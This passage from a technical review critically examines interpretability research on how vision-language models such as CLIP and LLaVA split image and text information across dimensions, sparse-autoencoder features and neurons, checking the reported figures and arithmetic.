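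Yan and colleagues report no error margins for these figures. For a later experiment, they say their results are averages of five runs, with relative standard deviations below 3% for accuracy. If that limit applies here, it is too loose to rule out chance, because 3% of 0.757 is 0.023, about three times the difference between removing image-dominant and random dimensions. The true variation may be much smaller. All four differences from random removal are in the predicted direction, which is some evidence for a real but weak tendency.

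The test also shows that the dimensions overlap in what they encode. Removing 554 of the 1,024 at random lowers accuracy by only about two points on either task, so the remaining 470 contain most of the information the classifier uses. A small drop in accuracy after removing a group therefore doesn't mean that the group holds little information about images, since other dimensions may hold the same information. Because the classifier works on images alone or on texts alone, the experiment does not test how CLIP uses the dimensions to match images with texts.

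### Groups that the rule cannot produce

The ablation has a more basic problem. If μ and σ are calculated from the scores of the 1,024 dimensions in the table, the stated rule cannot divide those dimensions into 426 image-dominant, 554 text-dominant and 44 cross-modal ones.

This follows from two facts about any set of 1,024 numbers. Their deviations from the mean add up to zero, and the squares of these deviations add up to 1,024σ².

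Each of the 554 text-dominant dimensions lies more than σ below the mean, so their deviations add up to less than −554σ. The other dimensions must balance this with a total of more than 554σ. The 44 cross-modal dimensions lie within σ of the mean and can contribute at most 44σ. The 426 image-dominant dimensions must therefore contribute more than 510σ, or an average of more than about 1.2σ each.

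The sum of squares is then too large. For a given total, the sum of squares is smallest when all the numbers are equal, so the image-dominant dimensions contribute at least

426 × (510σ / 426)² ≈ 611σ²

The text-dominant dimensions contribute more than 554σ². Together that is over 1,164σ², but the total for all the dimensions has to be 1,024σ².

The ablation may still show that two sets of dimensions differ slightly in what they encode, but it does not test the rule as stated, because the rule would produce different groups.

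Cross-modal dimensions make up only 4% of the dimensions in the ablation, which also conflicts with the description of them as the majority. The description does fit a different version of CLIP, for which Yan and colleagues report that 4.5% of dimensions are text-dominant, 82.0% cross-modal and 14.4% image-dominant.

### Constant offsets

A dimension's absolute activation depends on both its average level and how it varies between inputs, but only the variation can distinguish one photograph from another. So even with the right groups, a high score would not show that a dimension encodes anything about images.

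The constant coordinate from the first section (0.5 for every photograph, 0.1 for every caption) has a score of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. That would make it image-dominant in most models, although its value can't be used to tell one image from another.

An offset can also hide the fact that a dimension encodes the same content in both modalities. In the next example, the image and text in each pair share a signal s, but the image encoder adds 0.5 to it and the text encoder adds 0.1.

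| Pair | Signal s | Image value | Text value | Image's share | Share after subtracting each modality's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The score is 0.84, although the dimension carries the same information about images as about text. Subtracting the averages leaves only s in both columns, so the score becomes 0.5.

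A dimension can also look balanced when it distinguishes only between photographs. Suppose a dimension is 0.3 for one photograph and 0.7 for another, but 0.5 for every caption. The image's shares are 0.375 and 0.583, which average 0.48, close to an even split. After subtracting the averages, the dimension's score would be 1.

Some real dimensions resemble these examples. *Two Effects, One Trigger* reports that the dimensions whose averages differ most between modalities vary widely in one modality and hardly at all in the other. Their variation in the first modality may well carry information.

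It is less clear whether the gap as a whole is a constant offset. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) found that the distance between an image and its caption is nearly the same for all pairs, and cites earlier work that approximates the gap with a single constant vector at right angles to the embeddings. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* reports instead that the modality-specific part of an embedding varies from item to item. It also shows that such variation, unlike a constant offset, can change search rankings. If the modality-specific part lifts one candidate above another whose content is more similar to the query, removing that part reverses their order.

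Experiments in the same paper suggest that the average offset itself contributes little to matching. In six dual encoders, subtracting each modality's average nearly eliminated the distance between the averages. The share of searches that ranked the true partner first rose by one percentage point on average. The experimenters measured this share on sparse autoencoders' approximations of the embeddings. Moving both averages to the midpoint between them, as in *Mind the Gap*, closed the distance equally well but lowered the share by 8.4 points.

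The size of the remaining gap is therefore a poor guide to performance. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) explains why for image classification. A prediction depends on which class description scores highest for an image, and this ranking can get worse even as images and texts move closer on average. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proposes a correction that avoids this problem. It removes from Δ any part that lies along the directions in which the embeddings being searched vary, then shifts those embeddings only along what is left. In theory, this leaves search results unchanged when there is no noise and makes them more robust when there is.

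The Modality Dominance Score could be corrected more simply by subtracting each modality's average before taking absolute values. *TextME* (2026) uses this subtraction to let a network trained only on text embeddings work with other kinds of input. According to the paper, it removes the bias of each modality and preserves the content they share. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) also corrects for the standard deviation of each dimension in each modality. This second correction is unsuitable for scoring dimensions because it would hide real differences in how much a dimension varies across images and across text. A dimension with the same average and spread for both will usually score close to 0.5.

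Yan and colleagues' formula includes neither step. They found that normalising the embeddings made little difference, but normalising rescales each vector to length one, which does not remove an offset.

The ablation provides some evidence that the image-dominant dimensions are not all constant across images. A constant dimension can't help a classifier tell images apart, so if these dimensions were all constant, removing them would not have lowered accuracy on images. Removing them lowered it slightly more than removing random dimensions did. At least some of them therefore encode the content of images, although the score can't show which ones.

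### Modality fidelity

Yan and colleagues also devised a check that does not remove anything. If image-dominant dimensions really specialise in images, the images that most strongly activate one of them should have more in common than the images that most strongly activate a text-dominant dimension.

Each dimension is scored using the 20 images that activate it most. A separate image model measures how similar these images are to one another, and the result is compared with the similarity among 20 random images. One version of the score is the average relative increase in similarity over the random pairs. If two of the top images have a similarity of 0.33 and the random pair has 0.30, the increase is 0.03 / 0.30, or 0.10. The other version, the win rate, is the share of comparisons in which the top pair is more similar. The same is done for texts, with a separate text model.

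They call the result monosemanticity, meaning that a dimension responds to one coherent concept. Modality fidelity is then the difference between the groups:

visual fidelity = (coherence of top images for image-dominant dimensions) − (the same for text-dominant dimensions)

textual fidelity = (coherence of top texts for text-dominant dimensions) − (the same for image-dominant dimensions)

Both should be positive if the labels are right. For plain CLIP, all four results are negative.

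| Measure | Visual fidelity | Textual fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Average relative increase | −0.007 | −0.017 |
| Win rate | −0.007 | −0.069 |

The text-dominant dimensions had slightly more coherent top images than the image-dominant ones, and the image-dominant dimensions had more coherent top texts. Three of the four differences are close to zero. The largest, −0.069, means that the text-dominant dimensions' win rate on texts was about 7 percentage points lower.

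Yan and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that plain CLIP mixes the two kinds of information within single dimensions. That is plausible, but it would weaken the case for labelling those dimensions by modality. The fidelity results don't directly contradict the ablation, because they come from a smaller version of CLIP and measure something different. A dimension can help a classifier distinguish images even if its top 20 images have no obvious theme.

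Fidelity was positive on both measures only when the researchers changed the representation, either with a sparse autoencoder or with an added network whose outputs cannot be negative. With the added network, the average relative increase gave a visual fidelity of 0.043 and a textual fidelity of 0.210. DeCLIP, a model that also trains on pairs of images and pairs of texts, still had negative textual fidelity on both measures.

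### Experiments that use the groups

In one application, Yan and colleagues asked whether CLIP represents women and men through different kinds of features. They used the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP rather than CLIP's own dimensions. They removed the image-dominant features from images of women and men, and the text-dominant features from captions. They then classified each altered representation by whether it was closer to a female or a male reference example.

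| | Fall in accuracy without image-dominant features (images) | Fall in accuracy without text-dominant features (captions) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17.65% | 7.27% |
| Men | 5.64% | 28.67% |

They conclude that the model encodes feminine concepts mainly in image-dominant features and masculine concepts in text-dominant ones. Among captions about men, those with more text-dominant features also contained more sports words, such as "football" and "basketball".

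However, the classifier had only two possible answers. If removing features moved all the images closer to the male reference, accuracy would fall for women but not for men, even if the removed features were unrelated to femininity. Removing random features would help rule this out. Yan and colleagues describe such a control, but their results table does not include it.

The image-generation experiment used Stable Diffusion v2, a model that draws pictures from written prompts. The prompt was "Please draw an animal", and the researchers also encoded a reference picture of a horse. They then mixed the two embeddings, but only in the dimensions of one group:

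new value = α × (prompt's value) + (1 − α) × (reference's value)

Yan and colleagues describe larger values of α as stronger interventions, but in the printed formula a larger α mixes in less of the reference. Mixing in the text-dominant dimensions produced a recognisable horse without the reference picture's background. Mixing in the image-dominant dimensions transferred visual details, such as a fur-like background, and distorted the picture when the intervention was strong.

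They repeated the experiment with a sketch and an oil painting of a horse. With the image-dominant dimensions, the sketch led to mostly black-and-white pictures and the painting to more colourful ones. The paper is inconsistent about the text-dominant dimensions. According to the main description, the pictures looked similar for both references, but according to their caption, they also took on the style of the sketch or the painting.

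This is the most direct evidence that the groups affect a model's output differently, because the researchers changed the embeddings and observed the result. But they judged only a few pictures, by eye. The groups may also have differed in size. The ablation used the same version of CLIP, and if it also used the same groups, the researchers altered 554 text-dominant dimensions but only 426 image-dominant and 44 cross-modal ones.

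Another experiment used the groups to choose which dimensions to adjust when defending a model against manipulated images, and adjusting the text-dominant group worked best.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check the labels against human judgements of what is visual or verbal. They also tested only CLIP-family models, and leave open whether the findings apply to decoder models. Applying the score to a decoder model would require new data and a different interpretation, because the model's text positions can also hold information from the image.

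## What do sparse features show that single dimensions do not?

The shared space of a CLIP model has about 500 to 1,000 dimensions, but the model can distinguish far more concepts than that. If each concept has its own direction in the space, most directions must combine many dimensions, and each dimension contributes to many concepts. A score for one dimension, such as the Modality Dominance Score, would then average over all of those concepts.

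An invented space with only two dimensions illustrates the difficulty. Let three concepts have the directions

cat = (1, 0)

sink = (−0.5, 0.87)

black = (−0.5, −0.87)

The value of the first dimension rises when a picture shows a cat and falls when it shows a sink or something black, so it does not correspond to any one concept. The scheme still works if few concepts occur together, but if all three occur with equal strength, their directions add up to (0, 0), as though the picture showed none of them. Spaces with hundreds of dimensions have room for many more concepts, because they can hold an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

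### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding

The purpose of a sparse autoencoder is to recover such directions. Its encoder computes a score for every feature, and a selection step sets most of the scores to zero. Its decoder multiplies each remaining score by the feature's direction and adds up the results. For an embedding a,

z = TopK(aW + b)

reconstruction = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

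Here W and b are learned weights, d₁ to d_c are the learned directions, and c is the number of features, usually several times the number of dimensions. The list of activations z is called the sparse code. TopK keeps the k largest scores and replaces all the others, and any negative ones, with zero. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimise the average of

‖a − reconstruction‖²

Suppose a picture of a sink has the embedding (−0.4, 0.7) in the two-dimensional space, and the encoder uses the three directions as its weights, with b = 0. The scores are −0.4 for cat, 0.8 for sink and −0.4 for black. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the 0.8. The decoder returns 0.8 × (−0.5, 0.87), which rounds to the original embedding, so one score for "sink" can replace two numbers that had no clear meaning.

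The objective contains no term for modality. If the features divide into image and text features, the division comes from the embeddings, the limit of k active features, or both.

### Features that fire for one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on four models: CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, which are dual encoders, and AIMv2, which they class as autoregressive. They used 600,000 embeddings from COCO. They compared five methods and chose BatchTopK, which reconstructed the embeddings slightly better than the others with the same number of active features. BatchTopK limits the total number of active features in a batch. With 1,000 embeddings and k = 20, it keeps the 20,000 largest scores, so one embedding can use more than 20 features if another uses fewer.

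Their modality score is the image's share of a feature's average activation:

modality score of feature i = (mean of z_i over images) / (mean of z_i over images + mean of z_i over texts)

The modality score ranges from 0 for a feature that fires only for text to 1 for a feature that fires only for images. It averages a feature's values over images and over texts before computing the image share, so it reflects both how often the feature fires and how strongly. If a feature has the value 0.5 for one image in 100 and 0.1 for two texts in 100, its means are 0.005 and 0.002, and its score is 0.71. The Modality Dominance Score instead computes a share for each image-text pair and then averages the shares. This would not work well for sparse features, because most of them are zero for both the image and the text in most pairs, which would make the share 0/0.

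In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1, with a smaller group near 0.5. The pattern became much more pronounced when Papadimitriou and colleagues weighted each feature by its energy, their term for its average activation. Almost all the energy belonged to features that fired for one modality. Their claim that almost all features are single-modality fits this weighted result better than it fits the raw count.

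### Which features are stable

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, so a second run may find different features. To measure this, the researchers pair the features of two runs one to one so that the total similarity of their directions is as high as possible, then average the similarity over all pairs. Identical sets of features would score 1.

Across five runs on SigLIP2, the average was 0.16 for all 4,096 features but 0.92 for the 512 with the highest energy in each run. Those 512 account for about 99% of the total activation, so training only weakly constrains the rest. Many of the rare features still had recognisable subjects, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, while high-energy features stood for things like "red" or "two women".

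The raw count of one-modality features deserves less weight because seven in eight of those features come from the unstable remainder, most of which another run would replace. The count also depends on the training data. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained autoencoders on seven mixtures, from five images per text to five texts per image, the more common modality received more features. But their maps show a similar set of high-energy image and text features under every mixture.

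The high-energy features are stable across runs, so they are not due to chance. They could still come from a bias in the method, because all the runs used the same kind of autoencoder.

### The bridge score

If most active features belong to one modality, something has to explain how a photograph comes to lie near its caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues propose that an image feature and a text feature can work as a pair. Their bridge score follows from writing out the similarity of a matching image and text. When the reconstructions replace the two embeddings, their dot product is

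(Σ_i z_i d_i) · (Σ_j z′_j d_j) = Σ_i Σ_j z_i z′_j (d_i · d_j)

where z is the image's code and z′ is the text's. Each term belongs to one image feature i and one text feature j. The bridge score is the average of that term over all matching pairs:

B_ij = (mean of z_i z′_j) × (d_i · d_j)

The first factor is large if the two features are active together, and the second is large if their directions are similar. All the bridge scores add up to the average similarity of matching reconstructions.

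Suppose that one feature fires for photographs of surfboards and another for captions about surfing, and that the cosine between their directions is 0.4. Four matching pairs have these invented activations:

| Pair | Image feature | Text feature | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean product is 0.125, so the bridge score is 0.125 × 0.4 = 0.05. These two features would have modality scores of 1 and 0, yet together they bring surfing photographs closer to surfing captions. In CLIP-like models, the strongest links often join one visual feature, such as surfboards, to a cluster of related descriptions.

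Two features can also have a high bridge score without sharing any content. For example, if one feature is 0.5 for every image, another is 0.5 for every text, and the cosine between them is 0.2, their score is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. This is the same as for the surfing features, but the pair cannot help match images with texts because both features are constant. Subtracting the product of the two means from the mean product would correct for this, and is equivalent to subtracting the score for randomly matched pairs. The constant pair then scores zero. The surfing features both have a mean of 0.25, so their corrected score is (0.125 − 0.0625) × 0.4 = 0.025, half the original.

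### Does the autoencoder produce the split?

Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute part of the split to the selection step. They tested how well an embedding's value along each feature's direction separated images from text. Many directions did little better than chance, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, even though most features fired almost exclusively for one modality.

This happens because TopK compares each feature's score with those of the other features. Suppose a cat feature scores 0.30 for a photograph and 0.28 for its caption, so its direction hardly distinguishes the two. If the cut-off is 0.25 for the photograph and 0.29 for the caption, TopK keeps the 0.30 and sets the 0.28 to zero. If this happens for every pair, the feature's modality score is 1.

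This account does not cover every feature. Directions that separated images from text almost perfectly generally had very high energy, and some of them may only represent the modality gap. The reconstruction formula has no constant term, so the autoencoder has to build the average image and text embeddings out of features. Features that fire for every image or every text would be an efficient way to do this. They would also account for much of the total energy, which would make the weighted result look more one-sided than the features that describe content are.

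### The aligned autoencoder

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* goes further and argues that an ordinary autoencoder misses shared features that are really there. It starts from an equal-energy assumption, which it calls Iso-Energy. If a concept is truly shared, its feature should have the same average squared activation for images as for text:

mean of z_k² over images = mean of z_k² over texts

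(Energy here means the average of the squares, whereas Papadimitriou and colleagues average the activations themselves.) To favour such features, the researchers add a term to the training loss:

loss = reconstruction loss − β × (average cosine similarity between the codes of matching images and texts)

The added term is stricter than the assumption, because it rewards codes that agree for each image-text pair. Two features can have equal energy overall and still fire for unrelated images and texts. The weight β is around 0.0001. Above about 0.001, the autoencoder began to produce features that were always active, which make any two codes similar without describing anything.

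The team tested the method on artificial data with known features, whose similarities resembled those of CLIP embeddings. Each shared concept had almost the same direction in both modalities in one test and clearly different directions in the other.

| Artificial data | Autoencoder | Distance from true directions (lower is better) | Agreement with true activations (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
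| Same direction | Ordinary | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Same direction | Aligned | 0.184 | 0.52 |
| Different directions | Ordinary | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Different directions | Aligned | 0.185 | 0.81 |

When images and text shared the same directions, the ordinary autoencoder learned one-modality features that were not in the data, although it reconstructed the data almost perfectly. A good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee the right features. When the directions were different, the aligned autoencoder did not learn false shared features. Real embeddings may contain both kinds of concept and many intermediate cases, and these two tests do not show how the penalty affects a mixture.

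The next experiments used a million embeddings from each of six dual encoders, with 20 active features per embedding. The researchers classified features as shared or one-modality by comparing their energy in the two modalities. They then compared how much of the image-text alignment the two classes account for, and deleted the one-modality features to see how far retrieval fell. (Retrieval means finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption, and recall is the share of successful searches.)

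| Model | Alignment from shared ÷ from one-modality features: ordinary | Aligned | Fall in recall without one-modality features: ordinary | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.33 | 4.23 | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.57 | 4.09 | 0.039 | 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.07 | 16.02 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 8.74 | 16.58 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| SigLIP | 1.37 | 2.18 | 0.023 | 0.006 |
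| SigLIP2 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.007 | −0.006 |

The aligned autoencoder gives shared features a larger role in every model. The ratio rises more than tenfold in the smaller CLIP but only 1.6 to 3.9 times in the others, although the paper describes a more than tenfold increase across models. The paper's conclusion that shared features carry all the alignment is also too strong. In SigLIP2, one-modality features still account for about two thirds as much alignment as shared ones, and removing one-modality features from the smaller CLIP lowers its recall by 0.125.

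In five of the six models, removing the ordinary autoencoder's one-modality features hardly affected retrieval. These models can mostly match images to captions without the information those features encode.

In a further comparison on the smaller CLIP, results varied widely with the type of autoencoder. The baseline in the table uses matching pursuit, which picks the direction that best fits the embedding, subtracts its contribution, then repeats this on what remains. It had the lowest ratio of the five ordinary types, at 0.33. TopK had the highest, at 1.98, and its recall fell by only 0.05 when the researchers deleted its one-modality features, compared with 0.12 for the aligned autoencoder. When they allowed eight times as many features and 50 active ones instead of 20, BatchTopK reached a ratio of 2.71 with no alignment penalty, and the aligned autoencoder reached 2.69. TopK and BatchTopK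 reconstructed the embeddings less accurately, so the comparisons are not on equal terms, but they still suggest that the share of one-modality features depends partly on the autoencoder and not only on CLIP.

One application suggests that the shared features are useful in practice. To search for a sapphire starting from a picture of a ruby, one can add the text embedding of "is not red but blue" to the picture's embedding. The sum usually falls outside the region where image embeddings lie, because the text embedding includes a part specific to text. Adding only the text's shared features reduced a measure of this problem from 0.97 to 0.77 in the smaller CLIP and from 0.99 to 0.61 in SigLIP2, without harming retrieval on a fashion dataset.

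### One concept with two directions

The aligned autoencoder gives each shared feature a single direction. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) question whether real concepts have a single direction. For each of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, they trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, each with 8,192 features. They then ran both on matching image-text pairs from COCO and correlated each image feature's activations with each text feature's. A high correlation suggests that the two features represent the same concept.

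The cosine distance between features (1 minus the cosine) was smaller when they were highly correlated, but it stayed well above zero even at correlations of 0.8 or more. If a concept had one direction, highly correlated features would point the same way and the distance would be close to zero. An image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, and a pair about policemen had a distance of 0.50. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

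Lee and colleagues show why such differences would split an ordinary autoencoder's features. Let the image direction and the text direction of a concept both have length one, with a cosine of ρ between them. If the autoencoder gives each its own feature, it can reconstruct both exactly. If it uses one feature for both, the best compromise is the direction halfway between them. The squared cosine between that direction and either original is (1 + ρ)/2, which leaves a squared error of

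1 − (1 + ρ)/2 = (1 − ρ)/2

When ρ = 0.5, a single compromise feature loses a quarter of the squared length, so an autoencoder with spare features will keep two. On this account, the split reflects a real difference in the embeddings, which an alignment penalty hides. In the simplified case of a single concept, merging becomes the better solution once the weight of an equal-energy penalty exceeds 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), or 0.67 when ρ = 0.5. The original experiments used a far smaller weight, 0.0001, but their penalty also rescales the codes before comparing them. The formula therefore explains the trade-off but doesn't predict the weight at which merging becomes better in practice.

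The measured distances could partly reflect errors in estimating the directions. Two autoencoders trained on the same images would also find somewhat different features, and matching those features in the same way would give a baseline for the distance. Error is unlikely to explain all of the distance, because the stability results show a similarity of 0.92 between runs, which is a distance of only 0.08. However, that figure comes from a different autoencoder and from the most active features.

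Lee and colleagues also prove that if the embeddings of a photograph and its caption differ, at least one concept must have different directions for images and text. The proof assumes that the photograph and caption contain the same concepts in the same strengths. In practice, captions omit much of what a photograph shows, which would separate the two embeddings even if every shared concept had a single direction. So the modality gap is evidence for different directions only if this assumption holds.

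Their own method keeps the two autoencoders separate, then pairs each image feature with a text feature to maximize the total correlation. They compared it on CLIP ViT-B/32 with a single autoencoder for both modalities, trained with and without alignment penalties. The group-sparse penalty is lower when a matching image and text activate the same features. They retrieved captions and images from COCO by comparing the sparse codes instead of the embeddings.

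| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Right caption ranked first | Right image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One, with equal-energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One, with group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, unpaired | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, paired afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

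The paired autoencoders retrieve more than twice as well as the best alternative and reconstruct slightly better. But comparing codes puts the single autoencoder at a disadvantage. If it has one feature for surfing photographs and another for surfing captions, the codes for a photograph and its caption don't overlap at those positions, even when a high bridge score links the two features. Only the separate autoencoders had a pairing step to correct this. Pairing the single autoencoder's image and text features in the same way would make the comparison a better test of whether different directions are the cause. The equal-energy result is also not a direct replication, because these autoencoders used TopK instead of matching pursuit.

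The advantage nearly disappears in the largest model tested. With OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, the paired autoencoders ranked the right caption first in 27.4% of searches, and the single autoencoder with no penalty did so in 26.5%. In the same model, *Cross-Modal Redundancy* used an ordinary autoencoder and attributed most of the alignment to shared features, and deleting the one-modality features had almost no effect. In both studies, then, the split matters least in this model and most in the smaller CLIP. The retrieval percentages alone would be weak evidence for this, because larger models retrieve better anyway, but the deletion experiment doesn't have that problem.

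### A structured autoencoder in a decoder model

In a decoder model, an autoencoder can receive activations from image tokens and text tokens in the same layer. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained one set of features on both kinds of token in layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They were concerned that ordinary features often cover scattered parts of an image, so that a feature for a park bench might also fire on the grass.

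One method divides each image into regions by grouping patches that attend to one another and lie close together, and adds two penalties to the training loss. The first discourages a feature from firing in several regions. It sums each feature's strengths over the regions and squares the result, so the penalty is (1 + 1)² = 4 for one feature with a strength of 1 in two regions, but 1² + 1² = 2 in total for two features that each have a strength of 1 in a single region. The second penalty reduces the number of different features within a region, so that neighbouring patches tend to share them. Both penalties apply only to image patches.

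The team labelled the features by using other AI models to describe the image regions and text passages that activated each feature most, and to summarise what each set had in common. A language model then judged whether the two summaries agreed. The final two columns of the table show the share of all summarised features that have matching meanings in images and text, which is the product of the first two results.

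| Layer | Features with both an image and a text meaning: ordinary → structured | Of these, meanings agree: ordinary → structured | Agreeing features as a share of all: ordinary | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% | 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% |

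Liao and colleagues emphasise that among features with both meanings, agreement rose in every layer. But the structured autoencoder has fewer such features, and the share of all features that have two agreeing meanings fell in three of the four layers. The method seems to produce cleaner visual features but fewer shared ones.

The high percentages in the first column are consistent with the finding that most features in dual encoders fire for one modality. A feature counts toward these percentages if its strongest text passages share a theme, even if it fires a hundred times more strongly for images, which could give it a modality score of 0.99. Having a theme in each modality also doesn't show that a feature represents the same concept in both. For example, one feature fired for image regions showing pugs, but its text passages were summarized as "umpire".

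The most useful result for the dispute about the split is that, in layer 10, the penalties raised the share of features with an image meaning and no text meaning from 18.5% to 50.2%. Both autoencoders still explained more than 99% of the variation in the activations. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the autoencoder's training. The experiment does not test whether a concept has different directions in images and text, because image and text tokens shared one set of features throughout.

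### Tests that would separate the explanations

The reconstruction results so far do not establish what causes the split. In the smaller CLIP, the aligned autoencoder explained 83.7% of the variation and the ordinary one 85.9%. Lee and colleagues would expect a loss of this kind from merging two directions, but any added constraint could cause it. In SigLIP2, the aligned autoencoder showed no loss (88.5% against 88.4% for the ordinary one), which suggests either that the model's shared concepts have nearly the same directions in images and text or that the penalty merged few of them.

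If the TopK selection step causes the split, the encoder's scores before selection should show it. An experimenter could take a feature that fires only for photographs of cats and compare its scores for captions that mention cats with its scores for other captions. If the cat captions scored clearly higher but all fell below the cut-off, the direction would carry the concept in both modalities, and TopK would have hidden this in the text.

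Measuring whether a concept has one direction or two does not require an autoencoder. For cats, one can subtract the average embedding of photographs without cats from that of photographs with cats, then do the same for captions. Each subtraction cancels any constant offset between images and text. The cosine between the two differences estimates how closely the image and text directions agree. To allow for sampling error, one can compare it with the cosine between differences calculated from two halves of the photographs. The photographs with and without cats also need to match in what else they show, since cats often appear with sofas that the captions leave out.

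An intervention could then test whether the difference in direction matters. Lee and colleagues add a concept's image direction to the embeddings of photographs that lack the concept, then count how often the nearest images show it. Across 80 kinds of object, this worked better with their paired autoencoders than with autoencoders that had alignment penalties. A decisive test would also add the text direction to the same photographs, at the same strength, and repeat both additions on captions. The two additions should work equally well if the concept has one direction, but if it has two, the image direction should work better on photographs and the text direction on captions.

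## Which neurons in the language model respond to image tokens, text tokens or both?

Neurons are part of the model itself, unlike sparse features. The search for neurons that respond to both images and text began with CLIP. According to *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that a single neuron in CLIP can respond to both pictures of a concept and its written name, and coined the term "multimodal neuron". These neurons were in CLIP's image encoder, which receives only images, so the text they responded to was writing inside a picture.

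In 2023, Schwettmann and colleagues found similar neurons in a language model trained only on text. An image encoder supplied visual input, but the language model's weights stayed frozen. Some of its feed-forward neurons converted image features into the matching verbal concept, and removing them affected the model's captions.

### Sorting neurons by their strongest examples

Xu and colleagues extended the search to every feed-forward neuron in LLaVA-1.5 7B. They ran the model on about 23,000 samples, each a photograph with a detailed description, and recorded each neuron's activation at every image and text token. They labeled each neuron using only the 50 samples with its highest activations, so the labels describe the neuron at its most active and leave out the other 99.8% of samples.

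A sample passes the image test if the neuron's activation is above 2 on more than 4 image tokens, and the text test if it is above 3 on more than 2 text tokens. A sample is visual if it passes only the image test, text if it passes only the text test, multi-modal if it passes both, and unknown if it passes neither. The proportions of the four types among the 50 samples are the neuron's "probabilities" of being a visual, text, multi-modal or unknown neuron.

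For an invented neuron, the counts might be as follows.

| Samples | Image tokens above 2 | Image tokens above 3 | Text tokens above 2 | Text tokens above 3 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 6 | 1 | Visual |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Text |
| 15 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 5 | Multi-modal |
| 10 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Unknown |

The probabilities are 20/50 = 0.4 for visual, 0.1 for text, 0.3 for multi-modal and 0.2 for unknown. The last ten samples narrowly fail both tests, since exactly four image tokens and exactly two text tokens are not enough. Visual has the highest probability, so the neuron is "visual-prone". (Xu and colleagues use the same four numbers as an example but call the neuron "text-prone", apparently by mistake.)

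### How the cut-offs affect the labels

The invented neuron gets its label because the cut-offs are unequal. The other columns of the table show the results with equal cut-offs.

| Image cut-off | Text cut-off | Visual | Text | Multi-modal | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A neuron with an activation of 2.5 on many image tokens and many text tokens counts as visual, although it responds equally to both. If the cut-off were 2 for both kinds of token, the neuron would be classed as multi-modal, and if it were 3 for both, the neuron would be classed as unknown.

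The required numbers of tokens also affect how a neuron is classified. The image test requires five tokens and the text test three, so a neuron that reaches 4 on three of each counts as a text neuron. But five tokens are only 0.9% of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, whereas three are 3% of a 100-token description. A neuron that reaches 4 on 2% of each would do so on about 12 image tokens and 2 text tokens, and so count as visual.

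Unequal cut-offs could be justified if activations were generally higher on text tokens, but Xu and colleagues give no reason for their choice and report no results with other values. They also don't say whether the cut-offs apply to the original activations or to the rescaled ones used elsewhere in their paper, where each neuron's highest activation becomes 10. The scale matters most for the unknown neurons. On the original scale, an unknown neuron may just be weak, as the paper describes it. On the rescaled one, every neuron reaches 10 at least once, so an unknown neuron is more likely to be one that fires strongly on only one or two words.

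### The neurons of LLaVA and InternVL

Most neurons do not fit clearly into any of the four types. The table shows the percentage of neurons that have a probability above 0.8 of belonging to each type. It covers LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5 8B, the model Xu and colleagues used as a check.

| Model | Neurons | Visual | Text | Multi-modal | Unknown | None above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 352,256 | 5.4% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 69.2% |
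| InternVL 2.5 8B | 458,752 | 8.6% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 12.8% | 69.5% |

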